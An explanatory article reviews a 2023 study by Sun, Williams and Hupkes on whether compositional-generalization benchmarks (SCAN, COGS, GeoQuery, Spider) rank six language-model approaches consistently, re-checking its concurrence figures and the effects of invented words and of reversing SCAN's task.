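# Do compositionality benchmarks agree? The 2023 study by Kaiser Sun, Adina Williams and Dieuwke Hupkes

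## What the study asked and which tests it compared

Researchers compare language models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test examples. Several benchmarks are meant to test compositional generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. If two of them measure this ability, they should rank models in roughly the same order. In *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023) checked this by training six kinds of model on four datasets. They found that the ranking mostly changed from one test to the next.

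Kaiser Sun, Adina Williams and Dieuwke Hupkes did the study at Meta AI, the research division of Facebook's parent company. They published it in December 2023 in the proceedings of CoNLL, a conference on computational language learning held that year in Singapore.

### Compositional generalization

Suppose a model's training data contain "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake". To interpret "The baby liked the hedgehog", the model has to combine a familiar word with a familiar sentence position, though the two never appeared together in training. Kim and Linzen (2020) give this example in *COGS* and note that children can do this with new nouns at 20 months.

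An ordinary test would not reveal whether a model can generalize compositionally. Researchers usually split the examples at random, train on most of them and test on the rest, so the training and test examples come from the same distribution. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, showed how easy such a test can be. They trained networks to translate short commands into actions. With 80% of the commands available for training, the best network got 99.8% of the others right, and a similar network still got about 93% right with only 4% available. The test commands were new combinations of parts that had appeared in training. Even when training covered just 2% of the data, every simple command in the test set (one without "and" or "after") also occurred in the training set, eight times on average.

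Then Lake and Baroni kept the word "jump" out of all longer commands during training. The best network now got 1.2% of the new "jump" commands right. A test of compositional generalization therefore has to withhold certain combinations on purpose while leaving their parts in the training data. The rule for choosing what to withhold is called the splitting strategy.

### The four datasets

In each dataset, the model has to turn a line of English into a formal notation. Three of the datasets test semantic parsing, which means translating a sentence into an expression that a computer can process, such as a database query. In the fourth, SCAN, the output is a series of movements. Sun and colleagues included SCAN because many researchers use it.

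| Dataset | Source of the sentences | Example input | Correct output | Examples in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN | Rules | turn left after jump twice | `JUMP JUMP TURN_LEFT` | 20,910 |
| COGS | Rules | A hedgehog ate the cake. | `*cake(x4); hedgehog(x1) AND eat.agent(x2,x1) AND eat.theme(x2,x4)` | 51,155 |
| GeoQuery | People | what is the adjacent state of m0 | `answer(intersection(state, next_to_2(m0)))` | 880 |
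| Spider | People | (a question asking how far flights leaving Los Angeles go and what they cost, on average) | `select avg(distance), avg(price) from flight where origin = "los angeles"` | 4,376 |

SCAN and COGS are synthetic, meaning a program generated every sentence from a grammar. SCAN's grammar has 13 words, and the dataset contains all 20,910 commands the grammar can produce. COGS is closer to English, and Kim and Linzen cite an estimate that its sentence types cover 70 to 80% of naturally occurring sentences. The numbers in a COGS output are word positions counted from zero, so the example describes an eating event (`x2`) whose agent is the hedgehog (`x1`).

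GeoQuery and Spider are natural datasets, with questions written by people. GeoQuery's questions are about US geography; *Learning to Generalize Compositionally by Transferring Across Semantic Parsing Tasks* (2021) gives "What states border Texas?" as a typical example. In the version Sun and colleagues used, a placeholder such as `m0` replaces each place name. The dataset is very small, with 280 to 440 questions in each test set, so one answer changes a score by about a quarter to a third of a percentage point.

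Spider's designers meant it to test whether a model can handle databases that were absent from training. For *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation*, Shaw, Chang and colleagues (2020) kept 51 databases with more than 50 questions each and let all of them appear in both training and test, so that unfamiliar databases would no longer be the main difficulty.

Part of the case for natural data comes from an earlier paper that Hupkes co-wrote, *The Paradox of the Compositionality of Natural Language* (Dankers, Bruni and Hupkes, 2021). Dankers and colleagues point out that in synthetic data a phrase has the same meaning wherever it appears, much as (3 + 5) is always 8. Ordinary language is less regular. In "She hated bananas and she liked dates", the reader needs the first half to know which kind of dates she liked, and idioms such as "kick the bucket" do not get their meaning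 from their parts. Dankers and colleagues conclude that researchers should build compositionality benchmarks from real text. Synthetic data, however, give researchers more control. Kim and Linzen could make sure that "hedgehog" was never an object in training, and that rare constructions appeared often enough to test.

GeoQuery and Spider, the two natural datasets, both consist of human-written questions to databases, and Shaw and colleagues made seven of the eight splits that the study used for them. If results on the two datasets agree, any of these similarities might be the reason.

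### The splits

Researchers do not all mean the same thing by compositionality. In 2020 Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, in *Compositionality Decomposed*, distinguished five aspects of it and built a test for each:

- Systematicity is the recombination of known parts and rules.
- Productivity is the handling of sentences longer than any in training.
- Substitutivity means that swapping a word for a synonym leaves the meaning of the whole unchanged.
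- Localism concerns whether a model works out the meaning of a phrase from the phrase alone or from everything around it.
- Overgeneralisation is the application of a rule to cases that are exceptions to it.

Sun and colleagues adopted the idea that compositionality has several interpretations, and treated each splitting strategy as one of them. Their eight strategies cover only part of the older list. They test various forms of systematicity and productivity, but not synonyms, localism or exceptions.

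The first of the eight is the random split, which each dataset has and which serves as a baseline.

In a length split, models train on short examples and are tested on long ones. Sun and colleagues describe all their length splits as based on input length, but SCAN's is based on output length. Lake and Baroni trained models on commands that require up to 22 actions and tested them on commands that require 24 to 48. The difference matters because a short command can require a long output, as in "jump around left thrice", which is four words long but requires 24 actions.

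Two strategies, both for SCAN, hold out combinations of one command. In the Jump split, the training data contain "jump" only as a command on its own, and the test data contain combinations such as "jump twice". The TurnLeft split does the same with "turn left". Lake and Baroni's best network scored 1.2% on Jump and 90.3% on TurnLeft. They attribute the gap to the outputs. Commands such as "walk left" also require a left turn, so that action appears often in longer training sequences, whereas the jumping action occurs in training only with the bare command "jump".

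In a template split, no template from the training set may recur in the test set. For GeoQuery and Spider, a template is the correct output with its specific names or values removed. *Span-based Semantic Parsing for Compositional Generalization* (2020) gives the example of "new york" and "utah", which both become STATE. For SCAN, the templates come from the commands instead. *Compositionality Decomposed*, in its longer 2019 version, describes splits in which "jump", "around" and "right" all appear in training, but the combination "jump around right" appears only in the test set.

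Template splits can also test models on vocabulary they haven't seen. Shaw and colleagues found that 30.3% of the test questions in Spider's template split require a symbol that never occurs in the training outputs. T5, one of the models in the later study, got 53.9% of those questions right and 61.6% of the others, so some of the failures on this split may be due to the unfamiliar symbols.

Maximum compound divergence (MCD) is an attempt to avoid that. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, divide each example into atoms, the basic elements, and compounds, the combinations of them. Their illustration has two training questions, "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" The test questions are "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" and "Who produced Inception?" Every atom is old and the combinations are new.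 On a real dataset, an algorithm looks for the split in which the compounds of the two sets differ as much as possible while the atoms stay about equally frequent. It measures the difference between the compounds as

`D = 1 − Σ p^0.1 × q^0.9`

where `p` is a compound's share of all compounds in the training set, `q` is its share in the test set, and the sum runs over all compounds. `D` is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the sets have no compound in common. The small exponent on `p` means that a compound's presence in training counts for much more than its frequency. Take a compound that makes up 1% of the test set. It adds 0.01 to the sum if it is equally common in training, about 0.008 if it is ten times rarer there, and nothing if it is absent.

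This method requires a record of the rules that produced each sentence, which sentences written by people don't have. Shaw and colleagues therefore devised target maximum compound divergence (TMCD), which uses only the outputs. In GeoQuery, for example, `longest` and `river` are atoms and `longest(river)` is a compound. Every atom must appear in training at least once. The resulting splits have much lower divergence. `D` is about 0.74 for SCAN's three MCD splits, but only 0.19 for the TMCD split of GeoQuery and 0.18 for that of Spider. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the two methods define compounds differently.

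COGS has a generalization set instead of a splitting rule. Kim and Linzen generated 1,000 sentences for each of 21 kinds of new combination. Most kinds put a familiar word into a new role, as with the hedgehog. Others use new structures, such as clauses nested three to twelve deep when the training sentences nest them at most two deep. A model's score is its average over all 21 kinds.

The main comparison used 18 splits: eight of SCAN, four each of GeoQuery and Spider, and two of COGS. Sun, Williams and Hupkes call all 18 compositional generalization splits in their abstract, but four are random splits, which withhold nothing.

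### The six modelling approaches

Sun and colleagues trained each model separately on the training portion of every split. They were therefore ranking modelling approaches, each an architecture plus its training procedure, rather than single trained models.

Three of the six models are trained from scratch on only the dataset at hand. The one-directional LSTM is a recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word and updates an internal memory as it goes. The two-directional LSTM also reads the sentence backwards. The Transformer relates all the words of a sentence to one another at once, and most later language models are based on it.

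T5 and BART are also Transformers, but they are pretrained. Their developers had already trained them on large amounts of general text, and Sun and colleagues only fine-tuned them on each dataset. A pretrained model may therefore have learned a good deal about English words before the test begins.

The sixth approach, Neural-BTG, was the only one in the study designed specifically for compositionality. It first chooses a number of segments, then cuts the input into phrases and reorders them, and finally translates phrase by phrase, still using the full sentence as context (*Hierarchical Phrase-based Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, 2022).

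Some specialised systems solve SCAN completely, including one by Shaw and colleagues that scores 100% on every SCAN split they tried. Sun and colleagues left these systems out because they were too narrow. All six approaches are from an earlier generation than the large assistants of 2026, which carry out new tasks from instructions without separate training for each. The study did not test any model in that way.

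### Why agreement between tests matters

Researchers can't observe an ability directly, so they choose a task that seems to require it and treat the score as evidence of the ability. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. One way to check it is to give the same subjects another test of the same ability. If the results are similar, psychologists say the tests show convergent validity.

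Psychologists learned to worry about this from tests that went wrong. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) describe one in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*. An animal is shown a pair of items, such as two red shapes, and has to pick the pair that matches it, either two blue shapes or one red and one blue. Researchers took success as evidence that the animal could reason about "same" and "different", but later experiments showed that some animals were responding to how much variety a set contained. Failure can also mislead, since a child who does badly on a task may only be distracted.

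Sun and colleagues write that social scientists commonly compare a test with others of its kind, but that this is not standard in language research. They found very little work on whether datasets meant to test the same ability lead to the same conclusions. Most studies that compared results across datasets aimed instead to learn whether training on one task helps with another. Researchers therefore have little evidence to help them choose among compositionality benchmarks.

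Shaw and colleagues had already found conflicting results when they compared T5 with CGPS, a method built for SCAN. CGPS did better than T5 on SCAN's length split (20.3% to 14.4%) but much worse on GeoQuery's length split (9.3% to 39.1%). One of these tests may measure something other than compositional generalization, or handling long commands and handling long questions may be different skills that go by the same name. A single reversal isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. To find out how common such reversals are, Sun and colleagues measured the agreement between pairs of tests using concurrence, a metric from earlier research on question answering.

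## How similarly the tests ranked six models

The concurrence of two tests is the correlation between the scores that the same modelling approaches get on them. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, introduced the measure, and Sun and colleagues took over their definition:

`CONCUR(D1, D2; A, Eval) = CORR(P1, P2)`

`D1` and `D2` are two splits, `A` is the set of modelling approaches, and `Eval` is the scoring rule. `P1` holds each approach's score on `D1`, and `P2` holds its score on `D2`. `CORR` can be any correlation. Liu and colleagues used both Pearson's, which measures how close the scores come to a straight line, and Kendall's tau, which depends only on their order. Sun and colleagues wanted to compare rankings, so they report Kendall's tau.

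### Kendall's tau by hand

Tau (τ) is the number of model pairs that two tests order alike, minus the number they order oppositely, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if there are as many opposed pairs as matching ones, and −1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other. As *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) points out, the share of opposed pairs is (1 − τ)/2, so a tau of 0.7 means that the two tests order 15% of the pairs oppositely.

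Six models make 15 pairs. These are their mean scores on three of the splits, in percent:

| Modelling approach | COGS generalization set | GeoQuery TMCD | SCAN MCD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 82.9 | 54.1 | 11.1 |
| BART | 78.6 | 48.2 | 1.2 |
| Transformer | 56.1 | 37.9 | 0.7 |
| One-directional LSTM | 21.3 | 35.8 | 8.7 |
| Two-directional LSTM | 14.8 | 37.1 | 7.8 |
| Neural-BTG | 2.8 | 36.9 | 0.8 |

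COGS and GeoQuery rank the six models in almost the same order. Only the one-directional LSTM changes place, scoring higher than the two-directional LSTM and Neural-BTG on COGS but lower than both on GeoQuery. The two tests therefore rank 13 of the 15 pairs of models the same way and 2 the opposite way, so tau is (13 − 2)/15 = 0.73.

T5 also ranks first on SCAN's MCD3 split, but both LSTMs rank above BART and the Transformer. Of the 15 pairs of models, 8 are in the same order as on GeoQuery and 7 are in the opposite order, so Kendall's tau is 1/15, or 0.07.

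The published values for these two comparisons are lower, at 0.56 and −0.03. The difference must come from the random seeds, the numbers that determine a model's starting weights and other random parts of training. Sun and colleagues trained each approach with three seeds, except the LSTMs, which they trained with five because their results vary more. They don't explain how they combined the runs to calculate concurrence, but they probably used some kind of averaging. With six models and no ties, tau can only take values 2/15 apart, such as 1, 0.87 and 0.73, yet the published value for Spider's template and TMCD splits is 0.88. The mean scores on those two splits put the models in the same order, which would give 1.

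The paper also doesn't specify how it treats ties. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) describes two common versions of tau, one that divides by the total number of pairs and one that adjusts the divisor for tied pairs. The choice could affect the tau values for SCAN's length split, where the Transformer and Neural-BTG both average 0.0%.

### Agreement was low, even between repeated runs

Sun and colleagues report an average concurrence of 0.22 across all pairs of splits. If that figure is right, two tests rank about 39% of the model pairs in opposite order, on average.

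For comparison, Sun and colleagues computed each split's self-concurrence, which is its concurrence with itself across runs with different seeds. It would be 1 if the seed made no difference. The average was 0.76, so repeating the training reversed the order of about 12% of the model pairs. They treat self-concurrence as an upper limit on how well a split can agree with any other. However, the limit varies by split, and three of the published concurrence values are above 0.8.

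Liu and colleagues had suggested 0.8 as a rough threshold for high concurrence. Since the splits did not reach this on average even with themselves, Sun and colleagues lowered it to 0.7, about 90% of the average self-concurrence. Only 10 of the 153 pairs passed:

| Pair of splits | Concurrence |
|---|---|
| Spider template, Spider TMCD | 0.88 |
| GeoQuery random, Spider template | 0.84 |
| GeoQuery random, Spider TMCD | 0.83 |
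| SCAN template, Spider random | 0.76 |
| SCAN template, Spider length | 0.76 |
| Spider random, Spider length | 0.75 |
| GeoQuery template, Spider template | 0.74 |
| GeoQuery template, Spider TMCD | 0.73 |
| GeoQuery random, GeoQuery template | 0.73 |
| SCAN length, SCAN MCD3 | 0.72 |

Half of these pairs include a random split, which withholds no combinations. GeoQuery's random split even agrees better with Spider's template split (0.84) than GeoQuery's template split does (0.74). This counts against the idea that the template splits measure a distinct ability. They may largely rank models by how well they translate questions into queries in general. In the appendix, Sun and colleagues give examples of errors that have little to do with new combinations. BART adds or drops parentheses on both the random and template splits of GeoQuery, and Neural-BTG confuses left and right even on SCAN's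 random split. Sun and colleagues could not determine how much of the failure on the harder splits comes from such errors.

The count of ten leaves out a length split for COGS, which Sun and colleagues created for a separate experiment because COGS didn't have one. That split has four more values above 0.7: 0.81 with Spider's template split, 0.79 with Spider's TMCD split, 0.76 with COGS's generalization set and 0.75 with GeoQuery's random split.

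The overall average of 0.22 also looks too low. The paper's averages for natural, synthetic and mixed pairs imply 0.26. The appendix lists values for 136 of the 153 pairs, all except those with COGS's random test set, and the listed values average 0.25. Dividing their sum by 153 instead of 136 gives 0.22, which may explain the published figure. Leaving out the random splits raises the average to 0.28. Even with these corrections, the agreement would not be high.

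T5 has the highest mean score on 15 of the 18 splits and ties for first on another, so the tests disagree mainly about the order of the other five models. If two tests both put T5 first and ranked the rest at random, tau would average 0.33, because the five pairs of models that include T5 would always match. Among the 15 splits that T5 wins, the published tau values average 0.32. The comparison is rough, since variation between seeds lowers the published values, but T5's lead could account for most of the average agreement.

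### Natural and synthetic data

To explain the low agreement, Sun and colleagues first considered whether results on artificial sentences fail to carry over to sentences written by people. On average, natural splits agreed with one another much better (0.54) than synthetic splits did (0.22), and pairs of one natural and one synthetic split agreed least (0.19). The appendix values give the same averages except for the mixed pairs, which average 0.16.

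They look different when sorted by dataset. The following table uses the appendix values, and each figure is the average over all pairs of splits from the two datasets. For COGS, the table uses only the generalization set.

| | COGS | SCAN | GeoQuery | Spider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COGS | – | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| SCAN | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| GeoQuery | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Spider | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

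COGS is synthetic, but it agrees with GeoQuery slightly better than Spider does. SCAN is the outlier. The 100 pairs that include a SCAN split average 0.15, while the other 36 average 0.53. The overall figure is therefore low in large part because the study included eight splits of SCAN and only one or two of COGS.

The models rank differently on SCAN than on the other datasets. On SCAN's length split and all three MCD splits, both LSTMs beat BART and the Transformer. On GeoQuery and on COGS's generalization set, BART and the Transformer beat both LSTMs. The four SCAN splits agree moderately with one another, averaging 0.58, so the difference isn't just noise. SCAN's sentences are artificial, but it also differs from the other datasets in having a tiny vocabulary and not involving semantic parsing. Sun and colleagues note that the three semantic parsing datasets have much higher average concurrence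 than SCAN. Since the models rank so differently on SCAN and COGS, which are both synthetic, the study can't attribute the gap to how the sentences were produced.

The paper also contradicts itself on whether datasets of the same type agree better. In the abstract and results section, Sun and colleagues report that human-made datasets agree better with each other than with synthetic ones. In the conclusion, however, they write that comparing only datasets of the same type "does not increase consistency". The numbers support the abstract, at least for the natural datasets. Sun and colleagues make the same claim in the conclusion about comparing only pretrained models, or only models trained from scratch, but they give no concurrence values for this. The study included just two pretrained models, so each test could only rank one above the other.

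### The same dataset or the same splitting strategy

Another possible reason for the disagreement is that the splits test different interpretations of compositionality. If so, two splits made with the same strategy should agree even when they come from different datasets. Sun and colleagues found an average of 0.32 for such pairs and 0.38 for splits of the same dataset. They concluded that the source of the data matters more than the interpretation of compositionality. The gap of 0.06 is small, however, and they did not test it for statistical significance.

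The appendix values do not reproduce either average:

| Pairs of splits | Published average | Average of appendix values | Pairs in the appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.38 | 0.33 | 40 |
| Different datasets, same strategy | 0.32 | 0.22 | 10 |
| Different datasets, different strategies | Not stated | 0.22 | 86 |

The missing values for COGS's random test set can't easily explain the differences. Only one pair from the same dataset is missing, and even a perfect 1.0 would raise that average to no more than 0.35. Three pairs with the same strategy are missing, and they would have to average about 0.65 to raise that average to 0.32.

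On these numbers, sharing a strategy did not increase agreement. GeoQuery and Spider offer the fairest comparison, because both have random, length, template and TMCD splits. The average concurrence between the two datasets is 0.50 when the strategies match and 0.51 when they don't. The appendix values therefore don't support Sun and colleagues' finding that agreement falls when the strategy differs as well as the dataset.

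The evidence that the source itself matters is weaker. Average agreement between splits of the same dataset is 0.66 for GeoQuery, 0.51 for Spider and 0.22 for SCAN. Spider's splits agree with GeoQuery's as well as they agree with one another. Only GeoQuery's splits clearly agree better with one another than with those of every other dataset.

Length is the only form of compositional generalization that Sun and colleagues could test on all four datasets, using a new COGS split they created. The six concurrence values average 0.16. The three that involve SCAN are close to zero (−0.09, 0.01 and 0.01). The other three are 0.54 for COGS and GeoQuery, 0.26 for COGS and Spider, and 0.23 for GeoQuery and Spider. SCAN's length split is also the only one based on output length. But the value for GeoQuery and Spider is still low for two natural datasets that Shaw and colleagues split in the same way.

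### Very easy and very hard tests

A test that almost every model passes, or almost every model fails, can't rank the models reliably. To check whether this affected the results, Sun and colleagues correlated the average score on each pair of splits with the pair's concurrence. The Pearson correlation was 0.026, and they concluded that difficulty did not drive the results.

This check would miss the most plausible form of the problem. If very easy and very hard splits both give unreliable rankings, concurrence should be low at both ends of the scale and higher in the middle, and a straight-line correlation can then be zero. A very easy split paired with a very hard one also has a medium average, so it counts as an ordinary pair.

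Some individual splits do look distorted. On SCAN's random split, four models score between 99.1% and 100%, so differences of less than one percentage point decide the top four places. T5, the best model on most other tests, comes fifth with 94.9%, and Neural-BTG comes last with 12.3%. This split has negative concurrence with all four GeoQuery splits, down to −0.30. Removing it would raise the average of the appendix values from 0.25 to 0.30.

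Two tests can also agree closely when nearly all the models fail one of them. SCAN's template split and Spider's random split have a concurrence of 0.76, and the six models have the same order by mean score on both. But on the SCAN split, T5 scores 34.3% and the other five score between 0.0% and 1.1%. The order of those five probably reveals little about their ability to combine familiar parts.

### How much six models can show

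With only 15 pairs of models, a single concurrence value can be high by chance. Six models have 720 possible orders, and 20 of them have a tau of at least 0.73 with any given order, so two unrelated tests would reach that level 2.8% of the time. If both tests put T5 first, as most of these do, the other five models have 120 possible orders, and 14 of them reach that level, which raises the chance to about 12%. These odds are for single rankings and don't apply exactly to the published values, which seem to combine several runs. Still, a value slightly above 0.7 is weak evidence that two tests measure the same thing.

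Low values are just as sensitive to a single model. On Spider, the random and length splits agree with each other (0.75), as do the template and TMCD splits (0.88), but the values between these two groups are only 0.34 to 0.37. The main reason is BART, which ranks last on the random and length splits but second on the template and TMCD splits. Moving one model up four places reverses four pairs and lowers tau by 8/15, or 0.53. The averages are sensitive too, because all 153 values are based on the same six models. If one more or one fewer of them changed rank between splits as BART does, many of the values would change at once.

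Many of the models also score too close together to rank. On GeoQuery's TMCD split, the Transformer, both LSTMs and Neural-BTG all score between 35.8% and 37.9%. The test has 440 questions, so nine questions separate the highest of the four from the lowest. By comparison, *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) reports that its 899-item benchmark can't reliably distinguish models less than about two percentage points apart.

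Six of the 15 pairs are among these four models. Depending on the order of these four, the tau between this split and COGS's generalization set could have been anywhere from 0.2 to 1, instead of 0.73, and the tau with SCAN's MCD3 split anywhere from −0.07 to 0.73, instead of 0.07. The difference between the two examples might have disappeared with another set of questions.

Larger tests would help the rankings agree, though slowly where models are nearly tied. *STRABLE* (2026), which presents a benchmark for data tables containing text, derives how much two independent benchmarks of the same size should disagree. The expected disagreement shrinks exponentially as the benchmarks grow, but once they are large, the rate depends only on the two models hardest to tell apart.

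Self-concurrence does not capture error from the choice of questions, because every repeated run uses the same test questions. *BenchBrowser* (2026) describes measuring this error by drawing two random samples of questions from one benchmark, ranking the models on each, and computing tau between the two rankings. Sun and colleagues report no such comparison. Their average self-concurrence of 0.76 may therefore overstate how closely a split's ranking would match one from new questions of the same kind, and some of the disagreement between datasets may come from the choice of questions.

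## What changed when words, tasks or scoring were altered

Correlations between datasets can't show why the rankings differ, because the datasets differ in several ways at once. But if researchers alter one feature of a dataset, retrain the same models and find that scores change by more than they usually vary between runs, the alteration is responsible. Sun and colleagues altered the words in three datasets, added a reversed version of SCAN and compared different ways of scoring.

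### Words that a model already knows

COGS's training examples never use "hedgehog" as an object, but T5 was pretrained on about a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text, which almost certainly included sentences such as "I saw a hedgehog". T5 may therefore have already been trained on the combinations that COGS was designed to withhold, a problem called lexical exposure.

Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022), in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, compare testing models on words they may have seen in pretraining to a flawed version of a famous experiment with children. In the original, a child hears "This is a wug. Now there are two of them" and has to supply the plural. Because "wug" is an invented word, a correct answer suggests that the child knows the rule. If the experimenter said "slug" instead, the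 child might remember hearing "slugs".

COGS is meant to test whether a model that understands "X saw Y" can also understand "Y saw X" without ever having encountered it. Because the COGS task is new to T5, withholding the combinations during fine-tuning might seem a sufficient control. Kim and colleagues argue that this would instead test whether a model can adapt to a new task when certain words change position.

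They replaced the controlled words in two ways. First, they used invented strings, such as "bahufowu" or "dvalcxw", after checking that these didn't occur in T5's pretraining text. T5 splits such strings into fragments already in its vocabulary. Second, they added new items to the vocabulary, each with a new embedding, the list of numbers that represents an item inside the model.

T5 got 83% of the generalization set right with the original words and 64 to 69% with invented strings. The length and letter pattern of the strings made little difference. It got 32% with new embeddings that started as random numbers, but only 6% with new embeddings that started as the average of the existing ones, or with spare embeddings that T5 had never trained on. Kim and colleagues concluded that earlier work had substantially overestimated how well pretrained models generalize.

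However, T5 might also have done worse because the new words were hard to process. To check, Kim and colleagues wrote 12,000 more test sentences that used the words only in positions familiar from training. The table compares T5's percentage accuracy on these sentences with its accuracy on those that put the words in new positions. It leaves out the tests of new sentence structures, which T5 nearly always fails even with the original words.

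| Words | Familiar positions | New positions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.3 | 96.3 |
| Invented strings (four kinds) | 69.9–78.3 | 74.0–79.8 |
| New embeddings, random | 79.3 | 36.8 |
| New embeddings, average | 37.9 | 7.0 |
| New embeddings, spare | 40.4 | 6.8 |

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the words themselves caused some of the errors, but reply that accuracy fell much further in new positions. This was true with the new embeddings. With invented strings, however, T5 did at least as well in new positions as in familiar ones, so difficulty with the strings could explain the whole drop from 83% to 64–69%.

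The results for new embeddings are hard to interpret for another reason. In a follow-up with a smaller T5, the fully pretrained model got 28% and the same architecture without any pretraining got 75%. If new embeddings only took away an unfair advantage, the two models should have scored about the same. Pretraining seems to have made the model worse at using new vocabulary items. About 97% of the pretrained model's answers contained at least one new item, but the rest of the answer was usually wrong.

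Pretraining must also help in ways other than exposing models to English words. In *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, Orhan (2021) found that models pretrained only on non-English text, or only on computer code, did significantly better on SCAN and COGS than models trained from scratch.

More recent language models handle invented words well in some tests and badly in others. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models could tell from context when an invented word for a container stood for its contents. But they followed the rule that adjectives like "asleep" can't precede a noun only when the adjectives were real, not when they were invented. The models may not have recognized that the invented adjectives belonged to this class, so a failure with invented words doesn't necessarily mean that a model lacks the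 rule.

### The same change on three datasets

Sun and colleagues made two versions each of COGS, SCAN's TurnLeft split and two GeoQuery splits using invented strings. The strings alternate consonants and vowels in the first version and are random letters in the second. Each cell below gives the accuracy in percent on the original, the first version and the second version, in that order.

| Modelling approach | COGS generalization set | SCAN TurnLeft | GeoQuery random | GeoQuery TMCD |
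|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 82.9 → 50.0, 48.0 | 70.3 → 20.0, 17.7 | 92.5 → 89.4, 88.8 | 54.1 → 43.3, 43.1 |
| BART | 78.6 → 44.5, 33.5 | 63.1 → 37.7, 23.9 | 89.2 → 84.2, 79.9 | 48.2 → 40.8, 41.4 |
| Transformer | 56.1 → 57.6, 56.6 | 64.8 → 60.4, 61.9 | 82.3 → 80.5, 82.7 | 37.9 → 37.5, 37.6 |
| One-directional LSTM | 21.3 → 22.6, 22.3 | 61.1 → 69.4, 59.0 | 74.0 → 76.7, 77.1 | 35.8 → 35.9, 35.5 |
| Two-directional LSTM | 14.8 → 10.1, 14.7 | 34.1 → 42.8, 43.5 | 78.9 → 78.9, 78.6 | 37.1 → 36.7, 37.7 |
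| Neural-BTG | 2.8 → 0.0, 0.0 | 8.9 → 3.5, 2.4 | 79.0 → 69.0, 65.8 | 36.9 → 34.3, 35.3 |

On COGS, both pretrained models lost more than 30 points, while the Transformer stayed near 57% and moved from third place to first. This reversal may depend on the training procedure. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned T5 with similar strings for 300,000 steps, five times as many as for the original words, and got 64 to 69%. That would have kept T5 ahead of the Transformer. Sun and colleagues followed Orhan's procedure and don't discuss the difference.

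On SCAN's TurnLeft split, T5 lost about 50 points and dropped from first place to fifth. Scores on this split vary a lot between runs, with standard deviations above 10 points for several models, but T5's loss is far larger. T5 finished about 40 points below the Transformer. Losing the benefit of earlier exposure should have brought T5 down only to roughly the level of models that never had that exposure, so the strings probably also hurt T5 in some other way.

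GeoQuery's random split can serve as a control, because it doesn't withhold any combinations. T5 lost 3 to 4 points there and 11 on the TMCD split. One would expect this larger loss if earlier exposure had helped T5 with the withheld combinations. BART doesn't show this pattern. It lost 5 to 9 points on the random split and about 7 on the TMCD split.

Sun and colleagues write that performance dropped for the pretrained models but not for the others. However, Neural-BTG, which isn't pretrained, lost 10 to 13 points on GeoQuery's random split, while T5 lost only 3 to 4. Invented strings can evidently make a test harder for reasons unrelated to pretraining.

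### Did the tests agree better?

In their introduction, Sun and colleagues claim that controlling the words "has a positive impact on concurrence", but their averages are mixed. Among the four altered splits, average concurrence fell from 0.49 to 0.41. Without SCAN, it rose from 0.63 to 0.66. Average concurrence between these splits and the unaltered ones rose from 0.25 to 0.26.

The rise from 0.63 to 0.66 appears to come from how the results were averaged. Without SCAN, the original figure is the mean of three values, one for each pair of splits. The altered figure is the mean of 15 values, because each split now has two versions. Three of the 15 compare two versions of the same split, such as COGS with random letters and COGS with alternating letters, and these agree well (0.68 to 0.82). The other 12 average 0.63 in the appendix, the same as before the change. Between COGS and GeoQuery,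 average concurrence fell slightly, from 0.60 to 0.57. With SCAN included, leaving out the pairs that compare two versions of the same split lowers the average for the altered splits from 0.41 to about 0.35.

Sun and colleagues cite the TMCD splits of GeoQuery and Spider as an example of improvement. Concurrence between the two splits rose from 0.68 to about 0.8 after the team changed GeoQuery's words. By mean score, however, the original splits already ranked the six models in exactly the same order, and the altered GeoQuery split ranks them differently from Spider's. The published rise must therefore come from differences between individual runs.

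They also point out that many more pairs now exceed 0.7. But adding two new versions of each split creates many new pairs, so the count would probably have risen even without better agreement.

The altered splits also ranked the models differently from the originals. Concurrence between an original split and its altered versions was 0.54 to 0.69 for GeoQuery, about 0.6 for COGS and 0.23 to 0.29 for SCAN, while repeated runs of the same split averaged 0.76. The experiments are therefore good evidence that word choice can change a ranking, at least on SCAN, but not that controlling the words makes different tests agree. Sun and colleagues are more careful in the conference proceedings abstract than in the introduction. In the abstract, they say only that specific words affect "measurement consistency", not that controlling the words improves it.

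### Reversing SCAN's task

Sun and colleagues also used NACS to test whether the task itself affects the ranking. NACS keeps SCAN's commands and action sequences but swaps input and output, so a model receives the actions and has to produce a command.

Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018), in *Jump to better conclusions*, created NACS because they thought SCAN was too easy for simple models. A model can solve much of SCAN by translating the command piece by piece, without keeping track of what it has already written. In NACS, the model is given the actions and has to produce a command, which requires more memory. For example, four left turns can be described as "turn around left" or as "turn opposite left" done twice, and the model has to remember which one it started in order to finish correctly. Since several commands can be right, Bastings and colleagues accepted any command that produces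 the given actions.

They tested this explanation by removing the connections that fed each recurrent network its own previous output. On SCAN's random split, the altered networks still scored 100%. On the random split of NACS, they scored only 51 to 61%, while the intact networks scored 99.8%. On TurnLeft, the altered networks did better than the intact ones on SCAN (about 91% versus 59% for one type of network) but much worse on NACS (17% versus 56%), where only the direction of the task differs.

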